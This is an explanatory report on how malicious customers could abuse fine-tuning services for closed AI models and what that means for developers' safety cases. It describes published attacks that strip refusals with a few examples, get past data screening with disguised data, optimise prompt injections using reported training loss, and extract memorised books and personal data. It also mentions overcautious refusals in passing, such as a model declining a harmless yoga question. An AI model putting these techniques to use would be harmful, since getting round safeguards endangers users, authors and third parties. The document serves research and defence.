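# Malicious customers of fine-tuning services and the safety case for closed AI models

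## How customers fine-tune closed models, and what a safety case has to show

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually on a small dataset chosen for one purpose. Companies use it to teach a general model their house style, to make it sort documents their own way, or to avoid paying for long instructions with every request. A closed model is one whose developer does not release its weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's answers. Outsiders cannot train such a model themselves, so they use a fine-tuning service. The customer supplies the data, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell this service. OpenAI does too, but according to its *Deprecations* page, its remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

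A customer who wants to cause harm can also buy fine-tuning. This is a problem for the developer because its safety claims usually rest on tests of the model it released and on the refusals it built into that model, and fine-tuning changes the model after those tests.

### What the training changes

Suppose a furniture shop wants an assistant for customer support. It writes two hundred examples, each pairing a question such as "Where is my sofa?" with the reply a good clerk would give. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program runs the model on the question and records the probability of each token in the clerk's reply. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is about 3.0 for a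 token given a 5% chance and about 0.5 for one given 60%. The program then adjusts each weight it may change slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. One full pass through the examples is an epoch, and a job may run for several.

Afterwards the assistant also answers in the clerk's manner when a question matches none of the two hundred, because the model uses largely the same weights for every answer. The shop is paying for this spillover, but it also means that training on sofas can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning can work with little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

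In preference tuning, the customer supplies two replies to the same question, one better than the other. Training then makes the better reply more probable and the other less so, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. This suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to describe, such as tact. A common version, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs directly and, as Microsoft points out, needs no separate model to predict human preferences.

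In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader. The model produces its own answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one example from Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. The grader may compare the answer with a stored solution, use another language model to score it, or run the customer's own code, which Microsoft executes without network access and for at most two minutes. *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advertises that the method needs no labelled data. This matters to a provider trying to work out what a customer is teaching, because a reinforcement job may contain only questions and a scoring rule, with the model producing the answers during training, whereas a supervised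 dataset already contains them.

Providers often leave most of the weights unchanged. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA freezes the table and adds to it the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by *r* and *r* by 4,096. If *r* is 16, training sets only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original count. These additions are called the adapter. A provider can keep one copy of the base model and attach a different adapter for each customer, which is much of the reason the business is affordable. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* says customers can choose the adapter's size, and advises that a larger one can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

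### A tuning job from upload to use

The customer decides every line of the training file that starts a fine-tuning job. The provider's software checks the file's format. Microsoft, for example, requires one example per line and less than 512 megabytes per file.

Next, the provider may screen the content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceed a severity threshold, the job fails. The customer pays nothing, receives a message listing the categories that failed, and may revise the data and resubmit. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them.

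The customer picks the base model and the training method, and can adjust a few settings, including the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights. In a reinforcement job, the customer's grader also influences training. The provider controls everything else: the training code, the machines, the defaults, and the weights before and after training. The service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model, at the end of each epoch, and the customer can deploy any of the last three.

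The customer can then test whether the model does its job. Microsoft and OpenAI also run their own safety tests and can block deployment. According to Microsoft's page, its service logs only whether the model is deployable.

The provider then keeps the tuned model on its servers. The model "can't be downloaded", as Microsoft puts it, but it is for that customer's exclusive use, and the customer can delete it. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* likewise says that Amazon stores and manages the custom model. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting and removes a deployment after 15 days without traffic, but it doesn't delete the model, so the customer can deploy it again.

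After fine-tuning, the customer writes the prompts, including the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and can build the model into a product for other people, who may not know it was tuned. Every prompt and answer still passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can filter traffic, keep records or close the account. Much of the case for closed models depends on these controls, which the provider loses once the weights are public.

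Microsoft and OpenAI also let customers use a fine-tuned model as the starting point for another fine-tuning job.

### Refusals and where they come from

A refusal is an answer that declines a request, perhaps with a reason or a safer suggestion. Training on large amounts of text does not by itself make models refuse reliably, so developers have to train them to do so. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. It also examines the method's best-known side effect, in which the model learns to refuse in response to harmless wording that happened to occur in the harmful queries, and so turns down innocent requests that contain it.

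OpenAI's procedure is more elaborate. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, set out the version that went into GPT-5. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a sensitive prompt together with the written content policy and an instruction to consult it. The developers record its reasoning and answer, and a second model weeds out the unsafe ones. They then train on the bare prompt paired with the recorded response, so that the model comes to reason from the policy without having it in front of it. The second stage is reinforcement learning. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

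*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous set of instructions with *s* = 0 receives no reward, however useful it would be to the person asking. A refusal that points to a lawful alternative might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.4, for a reward of 0.4. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned a cruder rule, which was to comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show o3 fully answering a technical question about igniting fireworks, then refusing a more suspiciously worded request for the same facts.

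Fine-tuning services sell the same kind of training that developers use: supervised training on chosen answers, followed by reinforcement against a grader. Training gave the model its tendency to refuse, and more training can weaken it. *DataShield* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in that activity, but the tendency to comply had risen. This suggests that the tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but is less inclined to act on the distinction.

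Better refusal training might make a model's tendency to refuse harder to shift. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open models of eight or nine billion weights in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, and found that the choice of method changes how a model computes a refusal. No method could at once spread refusals across many components, avoid reducing general ability and keep refusals correctable with small edits. They advise against relying on current methods as a defence where security is at stake.

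### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in hazardous industries have long had to make such a case before running a system. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The standard definition they cite limits the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a model that answers questions in a chat window therefore does not yet cover the same model when customers can fine-tune it.

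*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, for instance that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon. Evidence is a test result or other established fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it nearly always relies on assumptions, such as that the test resembled real conditions. A developer might argue that the model could do no severe harm even without safeguards, that access to it adds little to what attackers can find elsewhere, or that its safeguards hold. Each of these arguments relies on different assumptions that a customer's fine-tuning could make false.

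*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a case of the last kind for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold *T*. To support this claim, the developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measures how long the team takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. A quantitative model uses those times to estimate how many real attackers would give up, and from that, the expected harm. The claim holds if the estimated harm stays below *T* and the developer can fix new vulnerabilities before they push it above *T*.

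The supporting claims include that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment, and that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. Clymer and colleagues were thinking of a model that behaves well only while under evaluation, but a customer's training job breaks the second claim in a much more ordinary way. Refusal training, the first safeguard in their table, is the only one stored in the model's weights. Tuning does not directly affect prompt and answer filters, identity checks or account bans, which sit outside the model. The red team attacks by typing inputs to the assistant. A safety case that covered a fine-tuning service would have to let the red team submit training jobs too.

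### Why evidence about the released model may not carry over

Customers with no harmful intent can also make a model less safe by fine-tuning it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular datasets of everyday instructions that excluded safety-related questions. They used LoRA, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. Both models fulfilled substantially more of the requests after tuning on either dataset. Safety fell far less when the researchers trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the harm comes from the new content rather than the mechanics of training.

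The variation between runs is just as much of a problem for a safety case. In the most extreme instance, the Llama model trained for four epochs on one dataset fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Some of that gap comes from randomness in how the models generate answers, but a test of one tuned model is still only rough evidence about another trained on the same data. These are small models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a large commercial one. The same reason for doubt still applies, because commercial services use the same kind of training.

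Fine-tuning also produces many models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small open models. Comparable counts for closed models are harder to find, but Microsoft says hundreds of customers have sent trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If each customer runs a handful of jobs, and each job leaves three deployable checkpoints, one base model would have thousands of descendants. Lee and colleagues warn against assuming that an AI system stays the same after certification, but the case they consider is a business whose supplier updates the underlying model. On a fine-tuning service, the customer's changes are what put the developer's certificate out of date.

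Stanford HAI's 2024 policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* addressed companies' argument that a model with guardrails should not count as high-risk. It objected that the same companies were selling customers the means to remove those guardrails. Fine-tuning lets customers change a closed model's weights without direct access to them, which in the brief's view brings the model's risk much closer to that of an open one. How much closer depends on how the provider uses the control it keeps.

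A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore has two ways to repair its safety case. It can gather new evidence on every fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, in which case the safety case depends on how good its automatic test is. Or it can make an argument that covers every model its service could produce, including those trained on data chosen to get past its checks.

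## Who counts as a malicious customer, and what they could gain

A malicious customer is an account holder who uses a fine-tuning service to cause or enable harm. Intent separates this person from other customers, but a developer also needs to know what access they have and how much they can spend to judge the danger.

A malicious customer has only the access that the service gives any customer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this black-box access and contrast it with the access of attackers who edit a model's weights directly or publish a tampered adapter for others to download. Within those limits, the customer can submit jobs repeatedly.

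Malicious customers' resources vary widely. Two of the attacks described below cost researchers less than $20. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies allegedly wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. The case shows that closing an account may not stop a customer who can open thousands more, although it did not involve abuse of a fine-tuning service.

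### Other people who can cause similar damage

A careless customer accidentally weakens the model's refusals by training it on harmless data. Fraser and colleagues produced this effect deliberately with everyday instructions, and Stanford HAI described it in 2024 in an early ChatGPT model. Such a customer has no reason to resist a repair, and will probably accept a corrected version if the provider reports the problem and offers one.

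An honest customer may also train on data that someone else has poisoned, for example by planting bad examples on a website that the customer collects text from. This customer is a victim and would want the provider's checks to succeed.

Someone who steals a customer's account gets the same access as the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use an AI account. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a stolen account includes fine-tuning, the thief can submit any job that a malicious customer could. The provider's checks on data and models still apply, but its identity checks were done on the real customer rather than the thief.

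Someone who downloads an open model and trains it on their own machines isn't a customer, and no provider can watch or stop them. They matter to a safety case mainly as a comparison, because an attacker turned away by a fine-tuning service may be able to do the same thing with an open model.

### Hard cases

A security firm may attack its clients' networks with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. It might want a model that refuses less, because an ordinary one turns down some of its legitimate work. The firm is not malicious under the definition, but its training job could look the same as a criminal's, and the resulting model would be just as useful to a criminal who got hold of it. A record of legitimate security work does not prove that a customer is honest, either. Companies pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws, and one extortionist in Anthropic's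 threat report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. A provider that wants to serve security firms would have to check who they are and control who can use the resulting models.

A safety researcher may attack a fine-tuning service to show that an attack is possible. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) did this to Google's service in *Fun-tuning*. They told Google about the attack in November 2024 and never used it on real victims. The definition of a malicious customer excludes them because they did not intend harm. By their own account, their fine-tuning jobs were indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and a service that accepted those jobs from them would have accepted the same jobs from a criminal. Researchers' demonstrations are therefore evidence about what malicious customers could do.

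A reseller, which builds a product on a model and sells access to it, counts as malicious if it courts criminals, because it is enabling harm even if it commits no other crime with the model. A reseller that merely turns out to have some criminal users may have been careless or unlucky. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot advertised to cybercriminals, which security researchers linked to xAI's model Grok. That service resold jailbroken access, which got round the model's refusals without retraining it, but a reseller could also sell access to a model fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The reseller's users would not need accounts with the model's provider, so the provider could act only against the reseller.

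Whether a customer counts as malicious in all these cases depends on intent, which a provider can rarely observe. OpenAI describes malware developers who, after the model refused their direct requests, asked for separate pieces of harmless code and probably assembled them elsewhere. It can be just as hard to infer intent from a training file. A safety case is stronger if it assumes that any customer might be malicious and assesses the worst they could do with the available access.

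### Four possible gains

A malicious customer can use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals, producing a stripped model that answers harmful requests it used to decline. The customer can also implant a behaviour that can make the model harmful to other people who use it. Fine-tuning can also provide capability uplift, meaning dangerous abilities that the stripped model lacks. The customer can also use the service to learn about the untuned model, including what text will manipulate it and what its original training data contained. A single job may bring several of these gains. For example, Li and colleagues note that one attack can implant a behaviour that waits for a trigger and also weaken the model's refusals in general.

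Removing refusals, implanting behaviour and adding capability cause harm only when someone uses the tuned model, so the provider can still prevent that harm by declining to host the model. But a customer can also learn things about the untuned model that could hurt people who never use the tuned one.

### What the service gives away about the untuned model

Fine-tuning services report the training loss so that customers can tell whether a job is going well. A customer who chooses both the input and the desired answer can therefore see how close the model is to giving that answer. Under the settings Google allowed in 2024, the loss could in effect measure this for the original model, which everyone else was using.

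Labunets and colleagues used it to improve prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. If a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email, an injection in that email could make the assistant send the user's other messages to the attacker. The researchers took 40 handwritten injections from a public benchmark and used the reported loss to guide an automatic search for surrounding text that made each one more effective. The success rate rose from 27.5% to 65% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 42.5% to 82% against the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

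Part of that rise came from repetition. When the researchers replaced the reported losses with random numbers, the search still reached 44% and 61%, so the leaked information accounts for roughly 20 percentage points against each model. The attacks cost less than $10 in total because Google charged nothing for tuning at the time. A single injection took 15 hours against one model and 60 against the other.

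The victims of such an attack would be users of the ordinary Gemini models, who have no connection with the attacker's tuning job. Evaluating the tuned model would not protect them, because the attacker can throw that model away. Google responded in April 2025 by restricting the training settings so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to an individual example. This blocked the attack as the researchers had run it. They expect any such restriction to make the service less useful to honest developers, who use the same settings and loss reports to train their models well.

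Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model memorised during its original training. Developers train their models not to recite such text, but this changes what the model tends to say and can leave the text stored in the weights. In an early demonstration, *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of examples and recovered nearly 70% of the email addresses in their test, for less than $20. OpenAI acknowledged the findings. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other closed models. Their co-author Cooper explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that some of these experiments tuned ChatGPT through its public service and recovered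 pieces of *New York Times* articles.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tried the same with whole books. They fine-tuned three models on a writing task that would suit an ordinary writing assistant, using the companies' own services for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested the models on copyrighted books that were not in the tuning data. Before tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words, whereas the tuned models reproduced passages of more than 460 words. Tuning on public-domain novels worked about as well as tuning on copyrighted ones, so a provider could not detect these jobs by checking the training data for pirated text.

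Researchers disagree about how much of a book a tuned model can reproduce. Liu and colleagues put it at up to 85–90%, but their measure counts any run of five matching words and pools 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper objects that researchers normally require about 37 words in a row before ruling out coincidence, and that the prompts may have given away some of the wording. Cooper still accepts the long passages as genuine. When Liu and colleagues tested a model on authors it had not been tuned on, runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the matched text. That is roughly 3% of an average book, though for GPT-4o and *Coraline* the figure was 69% of the book. Google's output filters lowered some of Gemini's scores, so a control outside the weights can keep working after tuning.

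This harms authors and people whose personal details were in the original training data. They may never have used an AI model, and the provider's terms of service give them no say in who fine-tunes one.

### Why arguments built for accidents fail

Suppose a developer examines 10,000 past tuning jobs and finds that ten of them produced a dangerous model that passed its checks. If the danger comes from accidents, that rate of 0.1% is a fair guide to the next 10,000 jobs. More formally, let *q*(*x*) be the share of honest customers' jobs that are of type *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability that such a job produces a dangerous model and gets past the checks. Then

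accident rate = Σ *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all types of job. A type that honest customers almost never submit has a *q* close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the accident rate even if its *f* is 1. A malicious customer is looking for exactly that type. The developer then needs to know the largest *f*(*x*) that such a customer could find, and the 10,000 past jobs contain very little information about it.

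The customer can also try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, though. A check may catch the same trick every time, which helps the provider, but a customer can also learn from each rejection, as when Microsoft's data check lists the categories that failed. Labunets and colleagues' search on random numbers shows how much an attacker can achieve without learning anything, by trying many versions and keeping the best.

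Some attackers have already automated this kind of persistence. In one Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected.

However, no customer has unlimited attempts, because each one takes time, may cost money and could lead the provider to close the account. A safety case can rely on these limits, but it then has to estimate how many attempts a determined customer could make and how much they would learn from each failure, neither of which can be estimated from an accident rate.

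### Have criminals used fine-tuning services?

Very little is publicly known about malicious customers of commercial fine-tuning services. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks on these services work, but there appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal carrying one out.

Anthropic's threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven categories are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation. Abuse of fine-tuning is not among them. Anthropic may not be well placed to detect it, since the Claude fine-tuning that Labunets and colleagues examined ran through Amazon.

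OpenAI has sold fine-tuning directly, and it has published threat reports since February 2024. By the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, whose abuses included scams and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), offenders typically combine AI models with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several models in one operation.

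Criminals may have easier options than fine-tuning. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports threat intelligence suggesting that they are moving from developing AI to sharing prompts, tools and access. Using a stolen API key or subscribing to a service like Kriminal.ai takes less work than preparing a training job.

Providers might also know of abuse and not disclose it, or they might be missing it, since the researchers' fine-tuning jobs looked so ordinary. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that a service is safe. It is even weaker evidence that the service is safe from the rare, very severe harms that matter most in safety cases, because there may be no earlier cases when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

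## Removing refusals: what was shown, and why little training is enough

Removing a model's refusals leaves it otherwise as capable as before. Researchers have removed refusals from models sold by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for as little as ten cents, using the same fine-tuning services as any other customer.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually give a model a fixed set of harmful requests before and after tuning and compare the share it answers, known as the attack success rate. They differ on what counts as an answer. One measure in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes every response that contains no refusal phrase, so gibberish would count as an answer. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to grade each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only those graded 5.

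Some scores also reflect how good the answer is. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests with an automatic grader. A refusal scores 0. The grader rates any other response from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and on how convincing it is. It then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, so an answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625.

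An average of this kind mixes willingness with quality. If a model answers a share *c* of the requests, and its answers have an average quality *q*, then

average score = *c* × *q*

If refusals count as zero, a model that answers every request with quality 0.4 has the same average score as one that answers half of them with quality 0.8. The second model could be much more dangerous, because an attacker can keep asking until it answers. A safety case therefore needs to report both how often a model answers and how good its answers are. It also needs a test of ordinary ability, because tuning that reduces refusals can damage the model. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-4 on passages from books. The tuned model refused less, but it often just repeated the question.

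Percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Qi and colleagues found that untuned GPT-3.5's answers to 1.8% of requests received the most harmful grade. Pelrine and colleagues used the same kind of grading but got 63.7%, because their requests were different and were worded to encourage an answer. How much fine-tuning changes the percentage within one study is more informative than the percentage itself.

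### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and raised the harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop the job. A separate set of ten examples with no toxic content raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. The tuned models also answered harmful requests unlike the training examples.

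A month later, Zhan, Fang and colleagues did the same to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in a testing exercise with the company (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, 2023). After training on 340 examples, the model gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%. The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing and sorting the examples. They had to guess the price of the training because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public.

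Zhan and colleagues also tried 16 harder requests of kinds the training had not covered. The tuned model answered ten directly and the other six only after some coaxing, while ordinary GPT-4 kept refusing those six. The training had left some tendency to refuse, which the headline figure of 95% does not show.

OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful inputs. Zhan and colleagues' training examples still passed when they wrote their paper, but the filter blocked them when Pelrine and colleagues tried them soon afterwards. The filter also rejected Pelrine and colleagues' own openly harmful datasets but accepted their harmless ones. Fine-tuning on one of the harmless datasets produced a GPT-4 that answered 80.8% of harmful requests when the wording encouraged an answer and only 3.5% when it did not. A provider that tested this model only with plainly worded requests would have found almost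 nothing wrong.

### Attacks on services that screen their data

In 2024, OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues had used in their early attacks. OpenAI and Amazon also began rejecting openly harmful training data. More recent attacks have got past such checks with data in which each example looks acceptable on its own.

Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *No, of Course I Can!*, attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's. After tuning, GPT-4o answered 57% of harmful requests and Haiku 72%. An earlier version of the paper, by Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), reports rates before tuning of 8.6% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Haiku, and a cost of about $85. OpenAI paid a $2,000 bug bounty for the finding, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

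The earlier version also reports attacks that failed. OpenAI blocked a dataset of openly harmful examples. Two older attacks that used only harmless data had worked well on open models, but after them GPT-4o answered at most 6% of harmful requests, a lower rate than before tuning. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that these two attacks failed because OpenAI moderated tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones.

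Murphy and colleagues tested the widest range of models: five from OpenAI (including GPT-4.1), three Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, while Google's Vertex AI service did not. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The strongest type of attack brought nearly every model close to the maximum StrongREJECT score. Of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, three scored about the same as before and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower.

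Screening reduced the damage by forcing attackers to disguise their data. Google did not screen, so Murphy and colleagues could compare openly harmful data with the disguised data they needed to pass screening elsewhere. The openly harmful data raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by about 50 percentage points more than the disguised data did, but the gap was only 10 to 20 points for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash.

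From these results, Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will serve any malicious purpose. Their evidence strongly supports the claim that the twin will comply. The claim that it is equally capable is less secure, as they acknowledge, because StrongREJECT checks whether an answer is specific and convincing but not whether it is correct. The model's MMLU results show that it kept its general knowledge, so it is likely, though not certain, to be as good at harmful tasks as the original would have been. Describing this as a release also leaves out that the provider still hosts the twin and can filter its answers or shut it down. But when Kazdan and colleagues put an output filter on open models they had attacked, the models still gave harmful answers to between 31% and 47% of requests.

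Murphy and colleagues recommend that developers prepare an inability argument, which is a case that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. Their results are a good reason to prepare one.

Google withdrew the Gemini 1.5 models in 2025, so part of this evidence also concerns models that nobody can now tune. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test of a commercial service in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*. They used a very small amount of harmless data to attack all four models for which OpenAI offered preference tuning in April 2026, and measured the answers to 300 harmful requests.

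| Model | Harmful requests answered after tuning | Compared with the untuned model | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 5 times | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 11 times | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55% | 6 times | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82% | 14 times | $0.10 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did no worse on school mathematics problems after the attack. OpenAI's checks accepted these jobs, although on the GPT-4.1 models they consistently blocked a different attack published by another group.

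OpenAI did not offer preference tuning on its newer models, such as GPT-5.5, so all the public demonstrations concern models some way behind the developers' best. They provide little evidence about how much harm a current leading model could do with its refusals removed. A developer has to measure the model's dangerous abilities directly to find that out.

### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

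It is surprising that ten examples can undo safety training that took a developer months. One explanation is that this training changes very little of how the model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and, at each token, compared the probabilities the two versions gave to every candidate for the next one. The measure they used, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

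*D* = Σ *P*(*v*) × ln(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

where *P*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *v*, *Q*(*v*) is the probability from the base model, and the sum runs over all tokens. *D* is zero when the two models agree completely.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. At the start of the answer, the safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, which makes *D* about 2.2. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the two models might give some token 60% and 55%, which makes *D* about 0.005. In real Llama and Gemma models, *D* was also high over the first few tokens and much lower after that.

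This suggests that a refusal depends heavily on how the answer begins. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by writing the start of the answers themselves. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they made its answers begin with a suitable apology, the figure fell to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time.

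Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper than to begin its answer with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to make a bomb and then stop to refuse. In reinforcement learning, once a model has learned to open with an apology, it almost never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

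Fine-tuning then has its strongest effect where safety training did, on the opening words of a reply. If a safety-trained model gives the first word of a helpful reply to a harmful request a probability of 0.1%, the loss (the training penalty) on that word is 6.9, compared with about 0.5 for a later word with a probability of 60%. Large losses produce large updates, so the opening changes first. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

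If this explanation is right, protecting the opening words during tuning should protect the refusals. Qi and colleagues found that it did against this attack, reducing the final share from 88.9% to 4.6%. But a customer can also train the model to behave differently after the opening. Kazdan and colleagues split the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

*P*(harm) = *P*(refusal) × *P*(harm after refusal) + *P*(no refusal) × *P*(harm after no refusal)

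Here an answer counts as a refusal if it opens by refusing. Most attacks make refusals rarer. Kazdan and colleagues' attack on Llama-3-8B can produce harmful content after a refusal, so protecting the opening words gives no protection against it. The tuned model still opened with a refusal 86% of the time, but the chance that harmful content followed a refusal rose from 4% to 65%.

Attacks can be so quick because safety training is shallow, but deeper training does not make refusals permanent. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. When they forced its answer to open with five harmful tokens, it continued the harmful answer only 3% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety less than the original model's, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*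 (2026) describes a newer training method whose effect stays strong up to the hundredth token, which also helps against forced openings.

### Refusal depends on a few internal directions

A second explanation concerns the model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model reads a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

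They found such a direction in each of 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights. When they removed it from a model's activity, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. They could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

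A customer of a closed service cannot edit the weights by hand, but their training job can change them. The edit is also very small, since it only subtracts the product of one column and one row from each weight matrix. Even the smallest LoRA adapter can make a change of that form. This helps explain why tuning can remove refusals on every subject at once while barely changing exam scores.

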